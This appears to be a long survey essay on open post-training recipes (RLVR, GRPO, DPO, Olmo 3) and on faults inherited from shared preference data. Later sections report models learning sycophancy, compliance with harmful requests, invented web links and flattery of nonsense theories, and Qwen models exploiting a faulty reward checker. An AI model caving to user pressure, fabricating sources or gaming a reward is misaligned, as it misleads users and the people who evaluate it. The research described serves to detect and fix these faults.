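RLVR raised the average score by about half a point on both the five development tests and the five unseen tests, while DPO had raised those averages by 3.4 and 2.0 points. RLVR's gains were concentrated in the three tests whose problems resembled its training prompts. Those gains may be slightly inflated, because the team chose the version of the model that scored best on MATH and IFEval. For the 70B model, the unseen average stayed at 44.4 after RLVR.

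The model's instruction following generalized poorly to new kinds of requirement. The training prompts used IFEval's 25 kinds, and the model met them 82% of the time. It met the new kinds in IFEval-OOD only 24% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had nearly the same gap, so Ai2's recipe was not unusual in this respect.

Results on unseen tests also weaken the claim that Tülu 3 outperformed Meta's own post-training of the same base models. The 8B version averaged 65.1 on the development tests, compared with 62.9 for Meta's, but on seven unseen tests it averaged 34.2, compared with 36.4 for Meta's. The 70B version averaged 47.2 on the unseen tests, compared with 51.3 for Meta's. Nobody outside Meta knows whether its engineers used some of those tests during development, so the true difference could be smaller.

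Ai2 ran RLVR on the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, using only MATH problems. DPO had lowered that model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and 75 steps of RLVR raised it to 67.3. The score was still rising when the team ran out of computing time, so more reinforcement learning might have raised it further.

### Naming the method and inventing it

*Tülu 3* calls RLVR "a novel method" in its abstract but also describes it as a simpler form of earlier work. In 2022, STaR had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the known answer, and fine-tuned on them. Also before Tülu 3, VinePPO used PPO with correctness on GSM8K and MATH as the reward, and other groups rewarded models for writing programs that passed tests. Ai2 extended the idea to following precise instructions, made it one stage in a recipe for a general assistant, and released the data and code. Ai2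 also coined the name RLVR, which other researchers now use routinely.

OpenAI had gone much further in private. In September 2024 it announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The plot that accompanied the announcement, which Lambert reproduces, shows accuracy on the AIME, a hard high-school math competition, rising with more compute in training and with more compute per answer. OpenAI did not publish the recipe. Tülu 3's runs could not have tested such long reasoning, because they cut answers off at 2,048 tokens.

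DeepSeek had introduced another component, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in its DeepSeekMath paper in early 2024. GRPO is a variant of PPO that needs less compute. RLVR uses a verifier to determine which answers earn a reward, and GRPO then uses those rewards to update the model.

### One group of eight answers

The additional network that estimates rewards for PPO is expensive to run. For the 405B model, Ai2 used an 8B estimator to save computing, and *Tülu 3* names GRPO as an alternative worth trying. GRPO has no estimator. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. Each answer's "advantage" is

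A = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

average = 2/8 = 0.25

standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433

correct answers: A = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong answers: A = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The positive and negative advantages cancel out, since 2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rarer. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even tokens in faulty steps of a solution that reached the correct answer.

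GRPO also takes PPO's limit on the size of each update. Let q be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The quantity to maximize for that token is

min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds q between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token in a correct answer stops gaining once it has become 20% more likely, and a token in a wrong answer stops losing once it has become 20% less likely.

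When all eight answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups. Unlike rejection sampling, GRPO can learn from failed attempts, but only when at least one attempt in the group succeeds.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Lambert's summary of the recipe begins with a separate model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying GRPO directly to a base model, with no SFT at all. R1-Zero then helped to start the main run, which had four stages:

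1. SFT on examples of long reasoning, to give the model a readable way of working through problems.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. SFT again, on answers selected by rejection sampling.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning.

Tülu 3 had added a short run of reinforcement learning to a recipe built around SFT and DPO. R1 relied mainly on reinforcement learning and used SFT to prepare the model for it. According to Lambert, published recipes shifted to large-scale reinforcement learning with the release of R1.

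Even models that only copied R1 got far better results. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared several 32B models on the 2024 AIME. OLMo 2, which Ai2 had post-trained much like Tülu 3, scored 4.6%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 15.7%, and a Qwen 2.5 model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers scored 70.3%.

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method but did not release the training data or code, so outsiders had to rebuild them. Many again used distillation as a shortcut. The OpenThoughts3 and s1 models used only SFT on reasoning written by stronger models, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 added DPO but no reinforcement learning.

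### Repairing GRPO

Groups that ran GRPO found several weaknesses in it. Two of the best-known projects, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, published fixes in 2025, and Ettinger and colleagues adopted many of them for Olmo 3.

One fix discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward. Olmo 3's software keeps sampling until it has enough groups with differing rewards, because otherwise the amount of data per step shrinks as the model improves. Another fix removes a length bias by giving every token equal weight, instead of every answer. When answers have equal weight, each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens, which does little to discourage rambling.

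Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. In the example above, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. The division had given too much weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. Removing it reduces the total influence of a question the model gets right one time in eight from about 66% to 44% of the influence of a question it gets right half the time.

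Ettinger and colleagues also raised the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability in one step, and removed the KL penalty that had been part of the objective since InstructGPT. They report that removing the penalty did not make training unstable or cause over-optimization.

The engineering was harder than the algorithm because the models reasoned at such length. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average and up to 32,000. For the 32B model, 20 machines only generated answers while eight did the training, and those eight still spent 75% of their time waiting. Changes to the software more than tripled the speed of generation. Much of that gain came from starting a new answer as soon as another finished and from updating the model's weights in the middle of an answer. Ai2's main 7B run took about 15 days with the first version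 of the software, and a repeat with the new version took six.

### Random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards unrelated to their answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. The model therefore got almost three quarters of the apparent benefit of RLVR without any information about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a more recent test.

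*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirmed the pattern with the same setup. Random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or declined. A Qwen model that had already been instruction-tuned gained only slightly.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. Such rewards push any given answer up as often as down, so they ought to do nothing on average. One theory is that the gain came from clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a 5% chance can rise only to 6% before it hits the limit, but a token with a 90% chance never hits it, because the limit would be 108%. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and if that habit leads to better answers, reinforcing it would raise the score, while a model without such a useful habit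 would gain nothing.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains from random rewards to leaked test questions instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards might have made it easier for the model to produce solutions it had memorized.

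Other researchers argue that strong models benefit because most of their sampled answers are good, so a random reward does less damage. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this explanation by training two OLMo 2 checkpoints of the same size and architecture on the same answers and random rewards. One gained more than the other on average. Because both learned from the same answers, answer quality can't explain the difference, so something each checkpoint had already learned must matter too.

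Prompt format may explain part of the effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that putting questions in Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base model's score, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that such differences can shift the starting point substantially. If an awkward prompt lowers a model's initial score, that score can rise a great deal without the model getting better at math. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the Dr. GRPO team found that correcting the prompt format could help more than reinforcement learning did.

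Correct rewards still beat random ones by almost eight points even on Qwen2.5-Math, and by more on newer problems. But Qwen was the usual starting point for open research on RLVR in 2025, and a 20-point gain on MATH-500 from training Qwen2.5-Math with a new kind of reward did not show that the reward mattered. Showing that would have required a comparison run with random rewards, a second model family, and problems written after the model's training data was collected. The gains in *Tülu 3* were much smaller, but they are easier to believe because they came from Llama.

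The choice of base model had already made a large difference in Ai2's experiments. After training on the Tülu 3 SFT data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.4. Model families can also differ in how they respond to a faulty checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit one, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, did not, even after researchers primed it to do so. A safety study that used only one of these families could easily reach the wrong general conclusion.

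### Olmo 3

Outsiders can't tell for certain whether problems leaked into Qwen's training data, because Alibaba has not released that data. Ettinger and colleagues give this as a reason for building Olmo 3, a family of 7B and 32B models for which Ai2 published everything from the pretraining text to the final weights. One version, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did. The team removed reinforcement learning problems that overlapped with the model's earlier training data, so researchers can use RL-Zero to measure what a reward contributes.

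The main reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, was trained in the same order as Tülu 3, with SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. SFT used about 2.3 million examples, most with long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or by QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. DPO used 200,000 delta-learning pairs of answers, all written by Qwen models. Much of this open data was generated by models whose own training data isn't public.

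Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, divided fairly evenly among math, code, precise instructions and general chat. Programs checked the math, code and instructions. The chat prompts, a fifth of the total, again relied on a model as judge, with another Qwen model grading the answers from 0 to 1. The team had found that training on instructions alone raised IFEval scores but made ordinary conversation worse, and the graded chat prompts prevented that.

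Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025. On December 12 it added Olmo 3.1 Think, which it made by continuing the 32B model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The table compares the stages with Qwen 3, the closest open-weight rival.

| Test (32B models) | SFT | DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
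| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| IFBench (new kinds of instruction) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 |

Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 on competition math and was far better at following instructions, but it trailed on programming, puzzles and knowledge. Its IFBench result was a clear advance on Tülu 3, whose training had barely helped with unfamiliar instructions. Ai2 had since trained on a wider range of requirements and combined up to five in one prompt. The longer run also lowered the chat score back to its level after SFT.

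DPO was still worth including. In a single comparison at 7B, the SFT model averaged 70.1. Adding only DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding only reinforcement learning raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1.

Reinforcement learning added far more to a model with a lower starting score. Olmo 3 Think scored 70.7 on the 2025 AIME after SFT and DPO, and all its reinforcement learning, including the 21 extra days, added 7.4 points. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a 32B model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, scored 8.2 after SFT and 23.3 after DPO, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 57.9.

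## What behavior did models inherit from shared preference data?

Open groups chose recipes mainly by their scores on helpfulness, knowledge, math and coding. Preference training also changed behavior that those scores didn't measure, and anyone who reused the data could get the same changes in their own models. In experiments from 2026, training on Ai2's open preference data made models more willing to answer harmful requests and more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

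### Safety and the early recipes

Tunstall and colleagues left safety out of the Zephyr recipe because safety examples are harder to assemble when all the training data comes from other models. None of their tests checked whether the model would refuse a dangerous request, so the tests could not have revealed a problem. UltraFeedback's ratings also left out safety, so a team that copied the Zephyr recipe would not train for safety and would not notice if the model lost it.

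Later recipes added safety data and safety tests. Ai2 added both for Tülu 3, though the 8B model's safety score still fell during DPO. Ai2 later released Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. Its preference set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the non-reasoning version, has about 260,000 pairs, and about a tenth of the prompts come from safety datasets. But training on a dangerous prompt makes a model more cautious only if the preferred answer is the cautious one. About half of the pairs use delta learning, which takes one answer from a larger model and one from a smaller model and always marks the larger model's answer as preferred. If the larger model complied with a harmful request and the smaller one refused, training on that pair would push the new model toward complying.

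### Tracing harmful answers to training pairs

Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, first investigated this problem in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes harmful requests that the model refused after SFT but tended to answer after DPO when they included a formatting instruction. One request asked for "a message spreading false information about a competitor" in no more than 50 words. Without the word limit, both versions refused.

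Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri looked for the pairs responsible by comparing activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads a text. They subtracted the average activations for the SFT model's refusals from those for the DPO model's harmful answers, which gave them a direction that represents the change in behavior. For every training pair, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one was a refusal.

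Xiao and Aranguri edited the 378,000 training pairs in three ways and repeated DPO each time.

| Change to the data | Drop in harmful answers | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None on grade-school math or instruction following |
| Swap chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small drop in grade-school math |
| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | None on grade-school math |

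Once the direction was known, ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing. Having GPT-5-mini judge them cost $500. When the team removed 30,000 pairs, using GPT-5-mini's judgments reduced the behavior less than using the ranking.

That method needs a known fault to start from. In June 2026 Goodfire published a method for predicting what a model will learn from preference data before anyone trains on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They ran Dolci's chosen and rejected answers through a Llama 3.1 8B model that had completed SFT, and recorded which groups of features were more active in the chosen answers. They predicted DPO would strengthen those features, then ran DPO to check. The predictions accounted for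 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%, partly because many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The analysis pointed to pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, often ones with a fictional setting. In one, the user asks a "rogue AI" in an invented world to find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. Tests then confirmed that DPO made four models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, refuse fewer harmful requests. Goodfire trained the largest on Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so part of the change was an improvement.

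Other findings were so odd that no one would have written a test for them. After DPO, the model gave more web links in response to sensitive questions, and almost all of the links were invented. It praised users who sent it nonsensical physics theories. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, because a group of preference pairs had a vivid version of that scene as the chosen response and a polite refusal as the rejected one.

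### What the fixes cost

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop a model from learning unwanted behavior. The most reliable was reward shaping, which adjusts the reward implicit in DPO:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly answer y shows the behavior, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose complying with a harmful request adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, and s is 1 for such an answer. A λ of 0.2 cancels the incentive, and a λ of 0.4 turns it into an equally large incentive to refuse. Removing training pairs can at most cancel an incentive.

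Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. It kept much of the benchmark improvement from DPO, but raising λ to get more refusals reduced that improvement. The paper's more cautious wording is a better guide than Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account that also advertises the company's software and claims "a similar performance boost" to ordinary DPO with no loss of safety.

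The narrower faults were harder to fix. The team tried to reduce the invented links, the physics flattery, the fan fiction and a tendency to recognize benchmark questions. Only the links declined by a statistically significant amount, and they remained more common than before DPO. DPO still strengthened the tendency to write fan fiction after the team deleted the fan-fiction pairs, probably because the SFT data contained a larger group of similar stories and other preference pairs rewarded fan fiction in general.

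### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In August 2026, Blank, Ying and colleagues measured one form of it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They selected 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is the percentage of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

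The table shows the rates for Olmo 3 7B Instruct at each stage and for versions the team trained from the same SFT model on parts of the preference data.

| Training | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on all of Dolci | 31.6% |
| The same, then RLVR | 33.0% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| More SFT, on Dolci's chosen answers | 21.3% |

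DPO more than doubled the rate, and RLVR left it about the same. The delta-learning pairs had a larger effect than the GPT-judged pairs. The delta-learning pairs contrast answers from two models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, while GPT-4.1 picked the GPT-judged pairs from the answers of 23 models.

Tülu 3 is a useful comparison because all its preference data came from a judge choosing among answers from many models. Its 8B model's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. When Blank and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on Dolci instead, the rate rose to 28.6%. When they kept Tülu 3's own prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers, it rose to 27.0%. A team could therefore reproduce the sycophancy by copying either the data or the method used to make it.

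Someone reading the pairs would not have predicted this, because they appear to favor correcting the user. Only 4% of Dolci's pairs are conversations with more than one turn. A user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and none of those shows a model giving in to a mistaken user. When a language model was used to judge all the pairs, it rated chosen answers as agreeing with the user's stated views slightly less often than rejected ones. When just one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time.

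### Where the sycophancy came from

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the two models that wrote the answers, which they call teachers. DPO favors whatever is more likely in chosen answers than in rejected ones, so when one teacher writes the chosen answers and the other writes the rejected ones, DPO in effect compares the two teachers. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%, a ratio of about 22. The team proposes that the student, the model trained on these answers, learns how its teachers differ, and that the logarithm of this ratio predicts how sycophantic the student will become.

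To test this, they trained 15 more models with different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. The table shows some of the pairs.

| Chosen teacher over rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
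| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

The first two rows support the theory well. The Llama teacher was far more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B but produced a less sycophantic student, because the gap between the two Llama models was proportionally smaller. The first student also gave in almost three times as often as the teacher whose responses it was learning to prefer. Similarly, the model in the delta-learning experiment wrote far more headings than any of its examples contained.

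The last two rows don't fit the theory. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model, yet training the student to prefer its answers doubled the student's rate of sycophancy, and reversing the preference halved it. Some other difference between larger and smaller Qwen models must matter too. The theory also doesn't explain how a student picks up a habit that never appears in its training pairs. Ordinary answers presumably contain subtler traits that go with giving in, but the study doesn't identify them.

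The choice of preference loss made little difference to sycophancy. KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of another method all raised it at least as much as Ai2's DPO run did. Extra SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect seems to depend on the contrast with the rejected answers.

Blank and colleagues also tried filtering the data, using Xiao and Aranguri's ranking method to choose which pairs to remove. Removing 30,000 pairs this way had cut harmful answers by 63%, but removing even 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy. Many of the delta-learning pairs apparently each contribute a little to the problem. Training on 10,000 random pairs raised the sycophancy rate only to 14.3%, while training on 75,000 raised it to 31.1%.

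Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci hardly changed general sycophancy, which seems to contradict these results. However, they used other tests, on which their SFT model was already highly sycophantic. Blank and colleagues' results show how a high starting rate can hide a change. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The doubling appears only when the user objects without suggesting an alternative. The test also required a single letter as the second answer, so the model could not defend its first one. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

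### Borrowed names and longer answers

Olmo 3's developers noticed other side effects themselves. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides on turning the delta-learning research into a production recipe, lists models whose answers identified them as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Much of the training data came from models like these, and some answers included the name of the model that wrote them. Ai2 filtered out answers that mentioned other developers and added a few hundred prompts about Olmo's own identity. It also removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, which a model could also have learned from its teacher models.

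Delta learning also rewards length along with quality, because the chosen answers come from larger models, which tend to write more. In a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the GPT-judged pairs favored longer answers almost as strongly. Geng and Lambert recall that the model did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in practice, which they attribute to length bias.

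For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in ordinary chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered math scores after DPO, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise one. With the limit, the 7B model also scored higher after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response.

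A model's outputs can also pass on its training data more directly. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn. Many of the outputs closely matched examples from its SFT data, including a math problem that was the same except for slightly different answer options. They argue that distilling from a model therefore means training partly on its original dataset. If so, faulty data could affect models whose developers never downloaded it, though the study didn't test whether faults carry over.

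### Did openness spread these faults or expose them?

In experiments, Dolci made Tülu 3 more sycophantic and made Llama models refuse less, so its faults can spread to models outside the Olmo family. How often this has happened in released models is unknown. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is an obvious model to check because its reasoning data used the same two Qwen teachers, but Blank and colleagues didn't test it.

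The case that openness exposes such faults is stronger. All three studies needed the individual preference pairs and a model from just before DPO, and Ai2 had released both. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 in September 2026 that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Both organizations benefit from this account, since Ai2 promotes openness and Goodfire sells debugging tools. But Blank's team worked at Stanford and Columbia, and others can rerun any of these experiments. Models developed privately can have the same kinds of faults. In April 2025, OpenAI published an explanation of how GPT-4o had become sycophantic, but outsiders couldn't check it because they didn't have the preference pairs.

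Goodfire's analysis of Dolci came seven months after Olmo 3's release in November 2025, so anyone who trained on the data in the meantime had no warning. The fault is also harder to fix than to find. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or letting a judge pick from a large pool of models, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3. But Ai2 used the same judging method for OLMo 2, and the resulting pairs taught the model to answer harmful requests if they came with a word limit.

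## Did large developers adopt methods because of open recipes?

Large developers took prompts, tests and a preference algorithm from open research, but it is much harder to show that a company chose a method because an open group had used it. Model reports usually cite the paper that introduced an algorithm and seldom explain why the team tried it.

The record is consistent with three explanations, and the right one differs by method. Companies may have followed open groups, open groups may have copied what they could afford from companies, or both may have reached the same methods separately because they had the same problems, such as the difficulty of running PPO.

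### What developers disclosed

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describe post-training in enough detail to compare. So does *Jais 2* (2026), which covers Arabic-English models from a university in Abu Dhabi, the company Inception and the chip maker Cerebras. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) covers a fully open model family from Swiss public institutions.

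The entries for Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Apple's models are based on short summaries by outsiders, and a dash marks information that is not in those summaries. "Checked answers" means that a program compared an answer with a known solution, ran the code or tested whether the answer followed an instruction.

| Date | Model | Preference method | Rejection sampling | Use of checked answers | Open work used or cited |
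|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | PPO | Yes | None described | HH-RLHF and other public preferences |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | DPO, then NVIDIA's RPO | Only a minimum score | Labeling preference pairs | DPO paper, UltraChat's method, ShareGPT prompts, RewardBench |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | DPO | Yes | Filtering code | DPO paper |
| Mid-2024 | Apple's foundation models | Apple's own reinforcement learning method | Yes | Filtering math and code | Research from Cohere |
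| December 2024 | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | DPO, then GRPO | Yes | Filtering SFT data, labeling DPO pairs | DPO and GRPO papers, public prompts |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | DPO | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | GRPO | – | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | Reinforcement learning | – | Reinforcement learning | – |
| July 2025 | SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | DPO | None described | None described | Tülu 3's preference data |
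| 2026 | Jais 2 | DPO | None described | None described | DPO paper, Tülu 2 and 3 data, unnamed public preferences |
| 2026 | Apertus 1.5 | DPO, offline and online | Only to verify some SFT answers | RLVR | Olmo 3's prompts, Tülu 3's loss, delta learning |

Outsiders' summaries of a developer's methods can be wrong. *Jais 2* lists Qwen 3 among the models that used DPO, but Alibaba's own outline of Qwen 3's training has two stages of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, with no DPO. *Jais 2* is also inconsistent about its own models. Its introduction lists both DPO and GRPO as training stages, but according to a later footnote, the team tried GRPO and did not use it in the released models.

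### Borrowed data and tests

Apertus 1.5's use of earlier open recipes is the best documented. Its developers, mainly at ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, took the prompts from Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data, and discarded the answers and labels. After they removed long prompts and ones that overlapped with their tests, 245,898 remained. They then generated new answers with 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. A large Qwen model scored the answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, the same four qualities that GPT-4 had rated for UltraFeedback in 2023. The team paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, noting that this fits the delta learning hypothesis. They trained the 70B model on these pairs with length-normalized DPO, which Xu and colleagues credit to SimPO and Tülu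 3.

The Swiss team also compared the setup it had inherited, ordinary DPO on these fixed pairs, with online DPO, in which a judge picks the best and worst of the model's own new answers. Both methods started from the same 8B SFT model. The table shows their scores on two instruction-following tests.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
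| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Ordinary DPO did little for the 8B model, so the final version used only online DPO, after RLVR. It therefore learned its preferences from its own answers rather than from the Dolci pairs that had made other models sycophantic, though the judge could have introduced faults of its own. At 70B, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so the team ran ordinary DPO first. The Swiss recipe also reverses the order used in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which put DPO before RLVR.

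Apertus is a case of a separate institution adopting the recipe, but a member of its core team, Valentina Pyatkin, had worked with Lambert on RewardBench. The Swiss team may have learned some of the recipe through personal contact as well as from papers.

Jais 2's reliance on open recipes is harder to trace. For supervised fine-tuning, its developers used Tülu 2 examples that they had translated into Moroccan Arabic and a mixture of Tülu 2 and 3 examples translated into Egyptian Arabic. For DPO, they began with "public preference collections" that they don't name, so readers can't tell whether UltraFeedback or Tülu 3's preference data was among them. They rewrote the prompts, had their own model answer them, and used a frontier model to criticize each answer and write a better one, which produced more than 200,000 pairs.

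NVIDIA used open work throughout Nemotron-4's post-training. It took prompts from ShareGPT and from LMSYS's collection of real chatbot conversations, and it generated others with a method similar to UltraChat's. In early versions of its preference data, NVIDIA had a language model judge which of two answers was better. On the part of RewardBench where the two answers are hardest to tell apart, the language model was right 54% of the time, while NVIDIA's own reward model was right 87% of the time. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* cites these scores to justify switching to the reward model. NVIDIA's reward model also topped the RewardBench leaderboard, so the company had an interest in presenting the benchmark as important. Still, this stated reason is better evidence of influence than a citation, because it connects an Ai2 benchmark to a specific change in a company's recipe.

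### DPO

DPO is the strongest evidence that open research led large developers to adopt a method. Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Jais and Apertus teams all cite the Stanford paper that introduced it. The dates are also consistent with companies trying DPO because of Zephyr and Tülu 2. Zephyr drew attention to Mistral AI's 7B base model in October 2023, and two months later Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, trained with DPO. NVIDIA used that Mixtral model to generate its first round of alignment data and published its own DPO recipe in June 2024. Meta published one in July.

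A company could have learned about DPO directly from the Stanford paper rather than from an open recipe. If it had copied the Zephyr recipe, its settings might match Zephyr's.

| Model | DPO learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr and Tülu 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | Not given |
| Jais 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
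| Apertus 1.5 70B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 25, with length normalization |

No company used Zephyr's exact combination of settings. Meta's learning rate was 20 times Zephyr's, and Jais 2's was 80 times as high, even though Cerebras, one of its developers, includes a Zephyr settings file in its customer guide. The β of 0.1 isn't evidence of Zephyr's influence either, because it was also the default in the DPO paper. The best learning rate depends on the size of the model, the batch and the data, so a team could have started with Zephyr's settings and reached any of these rates by tuning. No company copied Zephyr's settings wholesale, but Zephyr may still have prompted some of them to try DPO.

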